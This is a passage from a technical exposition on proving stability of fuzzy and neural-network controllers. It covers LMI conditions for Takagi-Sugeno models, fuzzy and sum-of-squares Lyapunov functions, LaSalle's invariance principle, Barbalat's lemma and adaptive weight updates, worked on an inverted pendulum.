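The third condition joins Sᵢⱼ and Sⱼᵢ because they always appear with the same factor hᵢhⱼ, so only the average of Gᵢⱼ and Gⱼᵢ has to satisfy it. In Tanaka and Wang's two-rule model of the cart, the force on the cart has little effect on a pendulum near 88 degrees, so the second rule's gains are about twenty to thirty times as large as the first's. With the first rule's gain, the second rule's system obeys roughly ω' = 8.7θ − 0.1ω, and the pendulum falls over. A test that required each cross pair to be stable would therefore reject this controller. The average of the two cross pairs is ω' = −212θ − 67.5ω, and Tanaka and Wang find a P that satisfies the conditions for this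 average and both matched pairs.

With r rules there are r(r + 1)/2 + 1 inequalities. If all rules share the same B, as for the pendulum, Gᵢⱼ + Gⱼᵢ equals Gᵢᵢ + Gⱼⱼ. The cross conditions then follow from the matched ones, so r + 1 inequalities are enough.

| Nonlinear terms | Rules | Inequalities | Inequalities if all rules share B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 11 | 5 |
| 4 | 16 | 137 | 17 |
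| 6 | 64 | 2,081 | 65 |

### Designing the gains and P together

If the gains are also unknown, the inequalities contain products PBᵢFⱼ of two unknowns and are no longer linear. A change of variables removes the products. Let X = P⁻¹ and Mⱼ = FⱼX, and multiply each inequality by X from the left and from the right, which does not affect whether it holds. The condition on rule i becomes

AᵢX + XAᵢᵀ − BᵢMᵢ − MᵢᵀBᵢᵀ < 0,

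where "< 0" means negative definite, and the condition on each pair is

AᵢX + XAᵢᵀ + AⱼX + XAⱼᵀ − BᵢMⱼ − MⱼᵀBᵢᵀ − BⱼMᵢ − MᵢᵀBⱼᵀ < 0.

X and the Mⱼ appear only linearly, so a solver can search for all of them at once. The solution gives P = X⁻¹ and Fⱼ = MⱼX⁻¹. For the pendulum's P and gains, the first rule has M₁ = (2.10, 0.90), and its condition gives the matrix [[−0.47, 1.45], [1.45, −6.62]], which is negative definite because its diagonal entries are negative and its determinant is positive, about 1.

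Torque limits can be added to the same scheme. On the set V ≤ c, the torque |Fⱼx| stays within a limit μ if the block matrix [[X, Mⱼᵀ], [Mⱼ, μ²/c]] has no negative eigenvalue, a condition that is also linear in X and Mⱼ. A designer can therefore require that the controller never saturate in the certified set.

### The pendulum, checked

The P from the hand calculation, [[5.29, 1], [1, 1]], belongs to V = 5.29θ² + 2θω + ω². For any closed loop ω' = −aθ − 3.1ω, its derivative is

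dV/dt = −2aθ² + (4.38 − 2a)θω − 4.2ω²,

which is negative at every nonzero state as long as a lies between 0.39 and 12.39. Both matched pairs have a = 2.19, and so does the averaged cross term, because the separate cross pairs have a = 0.49 and a = 3.89. All the conditions hold. Here even the separate cross pairs would pass.

The inequalities prove that V decreases wherever the model is valid, that is, for tilts up to 60 degrees. The region of attraction must still come from a sublevel set inside that strip, as Lee and Kim (2024) explain in *Harnessing Membership Function Dynamics for Stability Analysis of T-S Fuzzy Systems*. Since V = (θ + ω)² + 4.29θ², its smallest value at a tilt of 60 degrees is 4.29 × 1.047² = 4.70, at ω = −θ. The largest sublevel set that fits is therefore V ≤ 4.70. It reaches tilts of 60 degrees and speeds of 2.4 radians per second, and its area is about 10% larger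 than that of the set V ≤ 4.29 certified by the hand calculation.

The fuzzy rules contribute little to this improvement. With the plain linear controller −12θ − 3ω, a varies between 2.19 and 3.89, so the same P certifies the same set. The blended gains do reduce the maximum torque within the set, from 11.5 newton-metres with the linear controller to 10.6 with the fuzzy one.

The 60-degree limit is a modelling choice. On the strip up to 180 degrees, sin θ/θ varies between 0 and 1, and the gravity terms are 9.81 and 0. With the same gains, the matched pairs have a = 2.19 and a = 10.3, the averaged cross term has a = 6.25, and the same P still works. The certified set grows to V ≤ 42.3, but the motor has to deliver up to 31 newton-metres.

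### Why a stable system can fail the test

Lee and Kim's 2024 paper uses a damped oscillator whose spring stiffness depends on its position:

x₁' = x₂,  x₂' = −k(x₁)x₁ − x₂,  k(x₁) = 2 + λ(1 − sin x₁)/2.

The stiffness varies between 2 and 2 + λ, and two rules with these extreme values describe the system exactly. The system is stable for every positive λ. Its total energy, x₂²/2 plus the energy stored in the spring, changes at the rate −x₂² and so never increases. Convergence then follows from LaSalle's principle. But a common P exists only up to λ = 3.83.

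Part of the gap arises because the inequalities contain the matrices of the rules but not the way the weights depend on the state. A P that satisfies them therefore proves stability for all weights, even weights that change with time. Suppose that, at λ = 8, the stiffness could be 2 whenever the mass moves outwards and 10 whenever it moves back. A mass that leaves the centre at speed 1 would then return to it at speed 1.07, and its swings would grow without limit. The real spring cannot do this, because its stiffness at a given position is the same in both directions. But no test that leaves the weights arbitrary can prove stability at λ = 8, whatever function V it uses. This switching pattern is the worst possible for the oscillator, and it makes the swings grow once λ reaches about 7.

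Between 3.83 and 7, the oscillator is stable under arbitrary weights, but no single quadratic function decreases for both extreme springs, so a proof needs a non-quadratic V.

Because a common P must work for arbitrary weights, there may be none even for a trivial stable system. Lee and Kim (2023), in *On the Local Quadratic Stability of T-S Fuzzy Systems*, write x' = −x as a blend of the rules x' = −x and x' = 0, with weights 1 and 0. The second rule is never active, but it isn't asymptotically stable, so no P satisfies its inequality. An engineer would not write the model this way, but a rule at the edge of the model can cause the same failure in practice. In another of their examples, x₁' = x₂ and x₂' = −x₁ − (1 + x₂)x₂, one rule is an undamped oscillator because the damping vanishes at x₂ = −1. The system is stable at the origin, but it has no common P on the region up to that edge.

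### Relaxing the double sum

When the rules have different matrices Bᵢ, the requirement that every averaged cross term be negative is stricter than necessary, since a positive cross term does no harm if the matched terms outweigh it. For two rules let S = S₁₂ + S₂₁. Because h₁ + h₂ = 1, multiplying the derivative by h₁ + h₂ does not change it, but the products of weights now have the coefficients

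S₁₁, S₁₁ + S, S + S₂₂, S₂₂.

It is enough for these four to be negative definite, even if S is slightly positive. If the double sum is negative for all weights, a theorem by George Pólya, extended to matrices, guarantees that repeating this step enough times will find a proof for a given P. Each multiplication increases the number of inequalities. With three rules there are 6 for the original double sum, 10 after one multiplication and 15 after two; with 16 rules there are 136, 816 and 3,876.

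Another relaxation uses the inequality hᵢhⱼ ≤ (hᵢ² + hⱼ²)/2 to bound each positive cross term by the two matched terms. *Relaxed Conditions for Parameterized Linear Matrix Inequality in the Form of Double Sum* (2021) tested this on a discrete-time system with three rules and found a larger feasible region than an earlier condition gave. Kim and Lee (2023) extend the idea to triple and fourfold sums in *Relaxed Conditions for Parameterized Linear Matrix Inequality in the Form of Nested Fuzzy Summations*. They compared their conditions with the Pólya conditions on a three-rule system with two adjustable parameters, each between 0 and 10. The Pólya conditions found no controller anywhere in this range with triple sums, and found controllers in part of it with fourfold sums. Kim and Lee's conditions, with either triple or fourfold sums, found controllers in a larger part of the range than the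 Pólya conditions did with fourfold sums.

The drawback of these conditions is the number of inequalities, which cover every combination of included and omitted cross terms. Three rules need 48 inequalities for triple sums and 192 for fourfold sums, while four rules need 2,048 and more than a million.

These relaxations do not help with the oscillator above, because it has a single sum with no cross terms and its two inequalities are already exact for a quadratic V with arbitrary weights. Improving the result requires a different V or some information about the weights.

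### Functions blended with the weights

A *fuzzy Lyapunov function* gives each rule its own matrix Pᵢ and blends them using the rule weights hᵢ(x): V = xᵀ(Σᵢ hᵢ(x)Pᵢ)x. Since the weights change as the state moves, the derivative contains the extra term Σᵢ hᵢ' xᵀPᵢx, where hᵢ' is the rate of change of the weight. This rate depends on the system's motion, so the term does not fit into an LMI. The standard approach is to assume a bound φ on |hᵢ'|, solve the inequalities for the worst case, and accept only sublevel sets in which the bound holds.

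Lee and Kim (2024) measured how much this helps by searching for the largest λ at which each test passes on the oscillator. The speed limits in the table follow from the bound on h₁'. Since h₁' = (x₂ cos x₁)/2, the speed can be at most 2φ at x₁ = 0.

| Test | Largest λ | Restriction or cost |
|---|---|---|
| One P for both rules | 3.83 | 3 unknowns |
| Fuzzy V, φ = 2 | 3.83 | speed at most 4 at the centre |
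| Fuzzy V, φ = 1 | 6.78 | speed at most 2 |
| Fuzzy V, φ = 0.5 | 12.93 | speed at most 1 |
| Fuzzy V, φ = 0.1 | 53.05 | speed at most 0.2 |
| Longer state vector | 5.47 | 95 unknowns |
| Line-integral V | 7.75 | V contains an integral |
| True system | no limit | |

For the fuzzy V in the table, the inequalities include an extra free matrix that uses the fact that the weights always add up to 1, so their rates add up to zero. Without this matrix, every inequality contains the full worst-case term, and for φ of 0.5 or more the test passes only up to λ = 0.006, which is effectively never. The large values of λ at small φ are somewhat misleading because the certified region shrinks along with φ. The value of 53 for speeds below 0.2 is therefore not directly comparable with the value of 3.83 for the whole strip.

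Lee and Kim propose making V quadratic in a longer state vector, which contains the state, the products of weights and state, and the products of states with each other. The rates of the weights then come from the system's equations, so the bound φ is not needed. The 95 unknowns are few for a modern solver, but the number grows quickly with the number of states and rules. On this example the method does worse than the line-integral function, an older method in which V is an integral from the origin to the present state, like the energy stored in a spring. The line-integral function gets past the limit of 7 for arbitrary weights by using the fact that the stiffness depends on position alone. Lee and Kim argue that a function without an integral makes it easier to work out the certified region.

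### Using the shape of the weights

Lee and Kim's 2023 paper keeps a single P and adds information about the weights. At the origin, the blend is the linear system with matrix A₀ = Σᵢ hᵢ(0)Aᵢ. Away from the origin, the weights can differ from their values there, and the inequalities cover all differences up to a chosen bound b. For x' = −x, A₀ is −1 and the test passes.

With small enough b, Lee and Kim's test passes exactly when the origin is locally exponentially stable, provided the weights and the equations are smooth enough. A₀ is the matrix of the linearised loop, so for small b the test repeats the eigenvalue check that an analyst makes before looking for V. The test also certifies a region, which depends on how large b can be. In a four-rule example on the square |x₁|, |x₂| ≤ 1.57, every weight is 0.25 at the origin, and the test passes up to b = 0.26. On the diagonals of the square,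 this bound alone restricts the region to coordinates of at most 0.44. The certified region was still larger than the one from a fuzzy Lyapunov function, though Lee and Kim caution that one example does not make for a fair comparison. They also varied two of the system's parameters, with φ fixed at 0.85. At b = 0.2, each test passed for some parameter values where the other failed. At b = 0.1, their test passed wherever the fuzzy Lyapunov test did.

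One can also keep the common P and change the model. Sel, Koruturk and Sayar (2026), in *Estimation of Regions of Attraction for Nonlinear Systems via Coordinate-Transformed TS Models*, study the system

x₁' = −x₁² − 2x₂ − 2x₁,  x₂' = x₂³ − x₂

on the box |x₁| ≤ 1, |x₂| ≤ 0.5. Two nonlinear terms give four rules, and the solver finds a P with the certified set xᵀPx ≤ 0.17. They then write the system in the coordinates x₁ + 2x₂ and x₂, build a second model on a new box, and obtain another ellipse, part of which lies outside the first. Both ellipses belong to the region of attraction, so their union does too. A linear change of coordinates turns quadratic functions into quadratic functions, so the gain comes from the different box and the different way of splitting up the nonlinear terms. Sel and colleagues show the gain in a plot and give no number for it.

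Both ellipses are still much smaller than the true region of attraction. When x₂ = 0, the first equation is x₁' = −x₁(x₁ + 2), and every starting state on this line with x₁ > −2 converges to the origin. The first ellipse covers only the part of the line between −0.92 and 0.92, and no set inside the box could extend beyond 1.

### Polynomial rules

The rules need not be linear. In a *polynomial fuzzy model*, the entries of Aᵢ are polynomials in the state, and V may be a polynomial of higher degree. Lee and Kim's 2023 paper proves that quadratic and fuzzy Lyapunov tests with linear rules all fail on x' = −x³, because its solutions converge more slowly than any exponential. A polynomial model represents this system with one rule and no weights, and V = x² proves stability because its derivative, −2x⁴, is negative whenever x ≠ 0.

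Polynomial rules also make the model depend less on the weights. For the pendulum, sin θ/θ lies between 1 − θ²/6 and 1 − θ²/6 + θ⁴/120. For angles up to 60 degrees, the rules built from these bounds differ by at most 0.01, whereas the linear rules differ by 0.173.

To prove that a polynomial is never negative, a solver tries to write it as a *sum of squares*. This amounts to writing it as zᵀQz, where z is a list of products of the state variables and Q has no negative eigenvalues, and finding Q is again an LMI problem. For the pendulum with the linear controller −12θ − 3ω and the rule sin θ = θ − θ³/6, one can do it by hand:

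−dV/dt = 4.2(ω + 0.389θ³)² + θ²(4.38 + 3.27θ² − 0.637θ⁴).

The last bracket is positive for tilts up to 2.5 radians, so V decreases throughout that range under this rule.

The matrix Q grows quickly with the number of states. For a polynomial of degree six, it can have 10 rows with two states, 84 with six and 455 with twelve. Some polynomials that are never negative are not sums of squares, so a solver can miss a valid V. Design is also harder because, if P depends on the state, the change of variables that made the linear problem convex produces a term with the rate of change of X, which contains the unknown input. A common restriction is to let P depend only on states whose equations do not contain the input. For the pendulum, P can then vary with the angle but not with the speed.

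## LaSalle's invariance principle: when V only never increases

The energy of the oscillator with position-dependent stiffness stops decreasing for an instant each time the mass reverses direction. The energy is therefore only a weak Lyapunov function, which does not prove convergence by itself. But the mass can't remain at rest anywhere except the centre, because the spring pulls it away from every other position. LaSalle's invariance principle formalizes this argument.

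### The principle and its proof

LaSalle's invariance principle applies to a time-invariant closed loop x' = g(x), where g does not depend on time, and a closed and bounded forward invariant set S. Suppose V is continuously differentiable and dV/dt ≤ 0 everywhere in S. Let E be the set of states in S where dV/dt = 0, and let M be the largest invariant set in E, which consists of all states whose motions stay in E for all past and future time. Then every motion that starts in S approaches M. If M contains only the equilibrium, every motion that starts in S converges to it.

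The proof follows V along one trajectory that stays in a closed and bounded set. V never increases along the trajectory, and because it is continuous, it has a minimum on the set, so its values approach some limit c. The trajectory itself may not converge, but because it stays in a bounded set, there are states it comes arbitrarily close to at arbitrarily late times. These states are its limit points, and V equals c at each of them.

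Suppose a second motion starts at a limit point p. The original motion passes arbitrarily close to p at arbitrarily late times. It then stays close to the second motion for as long as we like, because nearby starts give nearby motions over any finite time and the equations don't change with time. Every state on the second motion is therefore also a limit point, so V equals c and dV/dt is zero all along it. Hence p belongs to M. A bounded motion always approaches the set of its limit points, so it approaches M.

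Barbashin and Krasovskii published the version for global stability in 1952, which Loría and Panteley translate from the Russian in *Stability, as Told by its Developers*. It requires that V be positive and grow without limit, and that no motion remain forever at a constant nonzero value of V inside the set where dV/dt can vanish. LaSalle's 1960 theorem shows that any bounded motion converges to M, whatever M contains. Loría and Panteley remark that the 1960 paper does not credit Barbashin and Krasovskii, whereas *The convergence problem for dissipative autonomous systems* (2015) describes LaSalle as quite clear in his papers about the influence of the Russian school. LaSalle later dropped the requirement that V be positive. His 1968 paper, *An Invariance Principle in the Theory of Stability*, requires only a bounded sublevel set on which V never increases. If M is a single point inside that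 set, the point is asymptotically stable.

The set S has to be bounded. Barbashin and Krasovskii gave an example, which Loría and Panteley reproduce:

x' = −2x/(1 + x²)² + 2y,  y' = −2(x + y)/(1 + x²)².

The function V = y² + x²/(1 + x²) decreases along trajectories everywhere except at the origin. On the trajectory starting at x = 1, y = 2.5, however, y never drops below 2, so x grows without bound while V falls from 6.75 towards a limit of at least 4. This can happen because the sublevel sets of V are bounded only for levels below 1.

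### The pendulum with a network or a fuzzy table

Let the pendulum's controller be u = −φ(θ) − 3ω, where φ is a neural network or a fuzzy rule table that takes only the angle as input, with φ(0) = 0. The closed loop is

θ' = ω,  ω' = 9.81 sin θ − φ(θ) − 3.1ω.

The torque 9.81 sin θ − φ(θ) depends only on the angle, like the force of a spring, so it has a potential energy U(θ), the integral of φ(s) − 9.81 sin s from 0 to θ. Adding the kinetic energy gives V = ω²/2 + U(θ), with

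dV/dt = ω(9.81 sin θ − φ(θ) − 3.1ω) + (φ(θ) − 9.81 sin θ)ω = −3.1ω².

V has the form "quadratic form plus the integral of nonlinearity", which *The birth of the global stability theory* (2021) traces to Lurie and Postnikov.

Suppose that φ(θ) is greater than 9.81 sin θ at every positive angle and less than it at every negative one. Then U is zero at the upright position and increases on both sides, so V is positive everywhere except at the upright equilibrium. The set E is the line ω = 0. A motion that stays on this line has ω' = 0, so φ(θ) = 9.81 sin θ, which holds only at θ = 0. Hence M contains only the upright equilibrium, and every motion in a bounded sublevel set of V converges to it. The condition on φ involves only the angle, so an analyst can check it by plotting φ(θ) and 9.81 sin θ together, regardless of how many neurons the network has.

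Take φ(θ) = 20 tanh(0.6θ). It reaches 9.81, the largest torque gravity can exert, at θ = 0.895, and it is larger from there on. Below that angle the curve bends downwards, so it lies above the straight line from the origin to the point (0.895, 9.81). This line has slope 10.97, which is more than 9.81, and 9.81θ is already more than 9.81 sin θ. By symmetry the mirrored condition holds for negative angles. Here

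U(θ) = 33.3 ln cosh(0.6θ) − 9.81(1 − cos θ),

which grows without limit, so the pendulum converges to θ = 0 from every angle and speed. The quadratic V had certified an ellipse reaching tilts of 57 degrees.

The same V also settles the single-neuron controller from the first section, u = −20 tanh(0.6θ + 0.15ω), whose torque never exceeds 20 newton-metres. For any controller u(θ, ω), set φ(θ) = −u(θ, 0). Then

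dV/dt = −0.1ω² + ω(u(θ, ω) − u(θ, 0)).

The last term is never positive if the torque does not increase with ω, and −20 tanh(0.6θ + 0.15ω) decreases with ω. Friction is then enough to make V fall whenever the pendulum moves, so this controller also brings the pendulum to θ = 0 from every initial state. This requires θ to count full turns, so it does not contradict the result that a controller using only the sine and cosine of the angle cannot stabilise the pendulum globally.

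The two-rule fuzzy controller for the pendulum had φ(θ) = (12 − 2|θ|)θ up to 1 radian and 10θ beyond. Its gain φ(θ)/θ is never below 10, so the condition holds at every angle. The shape of the membership functions doesn't matter, since any blend of gains above 9.81 is also above 9.81. But the weights may depend only on the angle, because if they also depended on the speed, the controller could add energy to the swing, like the oscillator's switching spring.

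A fuzzy table needs more care than a formula, because the torque can be too small between entries that are large enough. Suppose the table holds 0 at θ = 0 and 8.5 at θ = 1, and the controller interpolates between them. Both entries look right, because gravity exerts 8.25 newton-metres at 1 radian. At 0.5 radians, however, the controller applies only 4.25 newton-metres, while gravity exerts 4.70. The pendulum leaves the upright position and comes to rest about 52 degrees away, where the two torques are equal.

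When the condition holds only up to some angle, the argument proves convergence from a region instead of the whole space. The weak controller −5 tanh(2.4θ + 0.6ω) cannot overcome gravity beyond 21.3 degrees, where U reaches its peak of 0.068. The set with |θ| < 21.3° and V < 0.068 is forward invariant and lies in the region of attraction. It includes upright starts with speeds up to 0.37 radians per second and every release from rest below 21.3 degrees, which is the exact limit for releases from rest.

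### Why controllers for mechanical systems use energy

*Control-Oriented System Identification* (2025) notes that a mechanical system's energy is a natural candidate for V. But energy is nearly always a weak Lyapunov function, because friction and damping reduce it at a rate that depends on speed, and the speed is zero at the end of every swing. Energy-based proofs therefore need LaSalle's principle to get from stability to convergence.

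The proof requires little knowledge of the machine. For the pendulum with φ(θ) = 20 tanh(0.6θ), it requires only that the total damping be positive, not the exact friction. It doesn't require the exact mass either, because φ stays above gravity's torque for any mass below 1.22 kg. If φ is a network, training can therefore change the weights freely as long as φ stays above gravity's torque for θ > 0 and below it for θ < 0.

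Shi, Wang and Manchester (2025), in *Negative Imaginary Neural ODEs*, extend this idea to machines with many joints and to controllers with their own internal state. A system is *negative imaginary* if the energy it stores rises no faster than its input times the rate of change of its output. Mechanical systems have this property when force actuators and position sensors sit at the same place. Shi and colleagues build a controller with the same property out of neural networks. Its state ξ obeys

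ξ' = (J − R)(∇H(ξ) − ∇C(ξ)ᵀq),

where q is the measured position, C(ξ) is the force it applies to the machine, J is antisymmetric and R is positive definite. The controller's energy is H(ξ) = |G(ξ)|²/2. The functions J, R, C and G are trainable networks, and their architecture enforces the properties the proof needs.

The candidate W is the machine's energy plus the controller's energy minus q · C(ξ). Along the closed loop, W decreases at a rate equal to the machine's friction loss, which may be zero, plus gᵀRg, where g = ∇H(ξ) − ∇C(ξ)ᵀq. So W never increases. If W stays constant, g is zero because R is positive definite, and ξ is therefore constant. Since ∇C has full rank, q must also be constant, so the machine is at rest. The proof must still rule out rest states other than the target.

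That requires a bound on the controller's gain. Suppose the machine's potential energy is at least η|q|²/2, G stretches every distance by at least γ, and C stretches no distance by more than μ. The theorem requires μ² < ηγ². With one position and linear functions, the controller at rest pushes outwards with force μ²q/γ², because it uses positive position feedback, and the machine's spring pushes back with force ηq. If the controller's force were larger, the machine would drift away from the target. If the two forces were equal, the machine could rest at any position. The same inequality makes W positive.

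An upright pendulum has negative stiffness and does not meet these assumptions by itself. Adding the torque −12θ changes its potential energy to 6θ² − 9.81(1 − cos θ), which satisfies them with η = 2.19. A negative imaginary controller with μ < 1.48γ could then replace the term −3ω, so the pendulum would not need a speed sensor.

Shi and colleagues tested their controller in simulation on three masses of 10 to 30 grams, linked by nonlinear springs on a frictionless floor, so all the damping had to come from the controller. They trained it to minimise a quadratic cost over 10 seconds, from starting displacements of 1, 2 and 3 metres. It brought the masses to their equilibrium positions, while an LSTM recurrent network trained on the same cost kept them close to those positions but not at them. The new controller also reached a lower cost than both the LSTM network and a linear negative imaginary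 controller at each of six scalings of the starting displacements, from one eighth to four times the original. The linear controller has the same stability guarantee, so the networks' advantage over it is the lower cost.

### Finding the largest invariant set by differentiation

For the pendulum, we can see directly that no motion stays on the line ω = 0. In a system with more states, the set where dV/dt = 0 may be a complicated surface with no explicit formula, and its largest invariant subset is even harder to find. For polynomial systems, Liu and Fitzsimmons (2025), in *Symbolic Reduction for Formal Synthesis of Global Lyapunov Functions*, replace this search with a test that a computer can carry out.

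If a motion stays in the set where dV/dt = 0, every higher time derivative of V is also zero along it. These derivatives can be computed one after another using the chain rule and the equations of motion. If the first r derivatives all vanish only at the equilibrium, no other motion can stay in the set, so M contains only the equilibrium. If V is also positive and grows without limit, the equilibrium is globally asymptotically stable.

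Their example is a mass on a cubic spring with cubic damping:

x₁' = x₂,  x₂' = −x₁³ − x₂³,  V = x₁⁴ + 2x₂².

The first derivative of V is 4x₁³x₂ + 4x₂(−x₁³ − x₂³) = −4x₂⁴, which is zero on the line x₂ = 0. The second is −16x₂³x₂', which is also zero there. Every term of the third and fourth derivatives still contains a factor x₂, as does every term of the fifth except −96(x₂')⁴. On the line x₂ = 0, where x₂' = −x₁³, the fifth derivative is therefore −96x₁¹². This is zero only at the origin, so no other trajectory can stay on the line.

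Five derivatives are needed because a mass released from rest at x₁ at first has velocity of about −x₁³t, so V falls at the rate 4x₁¹²t⁴ and has lost only about 0.8x₁¹²t⁵ after a short time t. For the pendulum, three derivatives are enough, because the third derivative of V on the line ω = 0 is −6.2(9.81 sin θ − φ(θ))².

The test can be written as a logical formula stating that, at every nonzero state where dV/dt = 0, at least one of the second through r-th derivatives of V is nonzero. An *SMT solver*, a program that decides whether logical formulas over numbers can be satisfied, checks this formula. Liu and Fitzsimmons used it on three systems with two states each, including the one above. Their search found no strict Lyapunov function for any of them. With the derivative test, all three of their search methods found a weak Lyapunov function that proves global stability, in 0.1 to 1.8 seconds.

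Finding a weak V first and testing it afterwards is easier, but that V may fail where another of the same form would pass. Including the test in the search avoids this but makes the problem harder to solve. The degree of the polynomials also grows with each derivative, from 4 to 12 in the example.

The test needs derivatives, which a ReLU network or a table with triangular membership functions lacks at its kinks. For the pendulum, the direct argument still works there because it uses only the value of φ. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) also uses weak Lyapunov functions, because a ReLU network V may stay constant on the boundaries between its linear pieces.

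### Loops that change with time

The proof of LaSalle's principle relied on the equations not changing with time. Without this assumption, the conclusion can fail even for a system with one state and a V that always decreases. For example, if x' = −x/(1 + t)² and V = x², then dV/dt = −2x²/(1 + t)², which is negative whenever x is not zero. The solution with x(0) = 1 is e^(−t/(1+t)), which approaches 1/e, or about 0.37. The state keeps moving towards zero but slows down too quickly to converge to it.

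LaSalle, in *Applications of Liapunov Stability Theory to Control Systems*, gave an example closer to a machine, a mass on a spring whose damping grows with time:

x'' + (2 + e^t)x' + x = 0.

The energy never rises, yet x = 1 + e^(−t) is a solution. The mass starts at 2 and approaches 1 because the damping grows fast enough to hold it there against the spring. If the loop were time-invariant, the spring would pull the mass back to zero. LaSalle also showed that the unlimited growth of the damping causes this failure to converge. If the damping stays between two fixed positive bounds, every motion converges to zero, however the damping varies.

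LaSalle's principle also holds for control loops whose dynamics vary periodically in time. One example is a spring with stiffness 2 + cos t. Using V = (x² + x'²/(2 + cos t))/2, we can show that any constant damping above 0.29 is enough for convergence.

For other time-varying loops, the usual substitute is Barbalat's lemma. In *Variations on Barbălat's Lemma*, Farkas and Wegner (2014) state that if f(t) is uniformly continuous and its integral from 0 to t has a finite limit as t grows, then f(t) tends to 0. Uniform continuity keeps f from making ever steeper jumps, and *A gathering of Barbalat's lemmas and their (unsung) cousins* (2023) gives the condition that engineers use in practice to guarantee it, a bounded derivative. The lemma fails without such a condition, because spikes of height 1 whose widths shrink like 1/n² have a finite total area but never die out. If the slope is at most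 K, however, each return of f to a height ε contributes an area of at least about ε²/K, and infinitely many such areas can't add up to a finite number.

The lemma applies to f = −dV/dt. If V is never negative and never increases, the integral of f is at most V(0). So if f also has a bounded derivative, dV/dt tends to zero. This does not imply that x tends to zero. In the example x' = −x/(1 + t)², the lemma shows that 2x²/(1 + t)² tends to zero, but this happens because the denominator grows, not because x tends to zero.

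Suppose the pendulum's damping gain changes during operation, u = −φ(θ) − k(t)ω, with k(t) between 2 and 10 and φ(θ) = 20 tanh(0.6θ). Then dV/dt ≤ −2.1ω², so θ and ω stay bounded and the integral of ω² is finite. The derivative of ω², 2ωω', is also bounded, so ω tends to zero. Late in the motion the speed is tiny, so during any second the angle hardly changes, and neither does the torque 9.81 sin θ − φ(θ). If this torque were not also close to zero, it would change the speed noticeably within that second, because the damping torque k(t)ω is too small to oppose it. Therefore the torque tends to zero, and so does the angle. This argument fails in LaSalle's example, where k(t) is unbounded and the damping torque does not tend to zero.

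Often no further step is available. Farkas and Wegner illustrate the lemma with the system

e' = −e + w(t)p,  p' = −w(t)e,

where w is bounded and continuous. For V = e² + p² the derivative is −2e², and the lemma shows that e tends to zero. Nothing follows about p. If w is zero throughout, for example, p never changes. Adaptive laws, which adjust a controller's parameters while it runs, typically have this form, with e as the control error and p as the error in a parameter.

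### No convergence rate and little margin

A weak Lyapunov function, unlike the condition dV/dt ≤ −κV, gives no minimum rate of convergence. With φ(θ) = 20 tanh(0.6θ) and the damping term −3ω, small deviations of the pendulum halve about every 0.64 seconds. Without that term, only friction is left and they halve about every 14 seconds. LaSalle's principle gives the same conclusion in both cases. The mass with cubic spring and damping converges far more slowly. Averaged over a swing, V falls at the rate 4V²/7, so a swing of amplitude 1 takes about three minutes to shrink to 0.32 and almost five hours to shrink to 0.1.

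Farkas and Wegner derive a rate for Barbalat's lemma. If f has slope at most K, then |f(t)| is at most (1 + K) times the square root of S(t), where S(t) bounds the size of the integral of f from t onward. With f = −dV/dt, this integral is V(t) minus its final value, so using the rate requires knowing how fast V approaches that value, and a designer who knew this would have little need for the lemma.

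Because dV/dt is zero on a whole line of states, V alone cannot show that the pendulum stays near upright under a small constant disturbance. An extra torque d changes the derivative to −3.1ω² + dω, which is positive at any angle when ω lies between 0 and d/3.1. However small d is, every ring around the equilibrium therefore contains states where V increases. The pendulum does stay near upright, though, and settles at an angle of about d/2.19.

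Discretisation has a similar effect. Under the forward Euler rule with a step of 0.05 seconds, a pendulum at rest at θ = 1 keeps its angle for one step and gains a speed of 0.12. Its kinetic energy rises while its potential energy stays the same, so V increases by 0.008. The continuous-time proof therefore does not carry over to the discrete-time model, even though that model may well be stable.

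One remedy is to add a small multiple of θω to the energy. For φ(θ) = 20 tanh(0.6θ) and the damping term −3ω, let W = V + θω. For angles up to a full turn in either direction, φ(θ) − 9.81 sin θ is at least 2.19 times as large as the angle, and

dW/dt ≤ −2.19θ² − 3.1θω − 2.1ω² ≤ −0.59(θ² + ω²).

W is positive and strictly decreasing away from the equilibrium, so it is a strict Lyapunov function. With an extra torque d, W still decreases at every state within these angles more than 2.4|d| from the equilibrium. The quadratic function from the hand calculation, 5.29θ² + 2θω + ω², contains a cross term for the same reason.

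## Networks and fuzzy approximators that learn while they control

The controllers described so far use a fixed formula. An adaptive controller changes its weights while it runs, usually because part of the machine's dynamics is unknown in advance. The weights are then part of the closed-loop state, so V has to include them too. The designer derives the learning rule from the stability proof, choosing it to cancel the one term in the derivative of V whose sign is unknown.

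### Reading the update off the proof

Take a system with one state, x' = f(x) + u, where f is unknown and the target is x = 0. Suppose that a network with fixed features φ(x) and the right output weights W would match f up to a small error:

f(x) = Wᵀφ(x) + e(x),  |e(x)| ≤ ε.

The features might be bell-shaped functions centred on the points of a grid. The controller does not know W, so it uses an estimate Ŵ:

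u = −kx − Ŵᵀφ(x).

With W̃ = W − Ŵ for the weight error, the closed loop is x' = −kx + W̃ᵀφ(x) + e(x). Now let V = x²/2 + |W̃|²/(2γ), where γ is a positive learning rate. Since W is constant, W̃ changes at the rate −Ŵ', and

dV/dt = −kx² + x e(x) + W̃ᵀ(xφ(x) − Ŵ'/γ).

The last term is the troublesome one, because W̃ is unknown. But the bracket contains only quantities that the controller has, and it can make the bracket zero by setting

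Ŵ' = γxφ(x).

Each weight changes in proportion to the error x and to the current activity of its feature. *Adaptive Control as an Information Gradient Flow* (Patil, 2026) gives the general form for a tracking error with many components. In that form also, the interaction between the tracking error and the weight error shifts V between its two parts without changing the total, and only the feedback term −kx² reduces it.

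If the network can match f exactly, dV/dt = −kx². The weights then stay bounded and x tends to zero, but, as in the earlier example for Barbalat's lemma, this doesn't prove that W̃ tends to zero.

The pendulum shows how wrong the weight can remain. Suppose the controller knows everything except the size of gravity's torque, w sin θ with w = 9.81. Let s = ω + θ, so that θ' = s − θ and the angle goes to zero if s does. The controller u = −5s − 0.9ω − ŵ sin θ gives

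s' = −5s + (9.81 − ŵ) sin θ,

and the update is ŵ' = γs sin θ. Near upright, this loop is stable for any fixed ŵ above 4.81. If ŵ starts at 7, γ is 10 and the pendulum starts from rest at a tilt of 0.1 radians, it returns to upright and ŵ ends at about 7.1. After that sin θ is zero and the weight has no reason to move. If ŵ starts at 0, the pendulum first tips further, until the growing weight is large enough to bring it back.

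### The same proof for fuzzy rules

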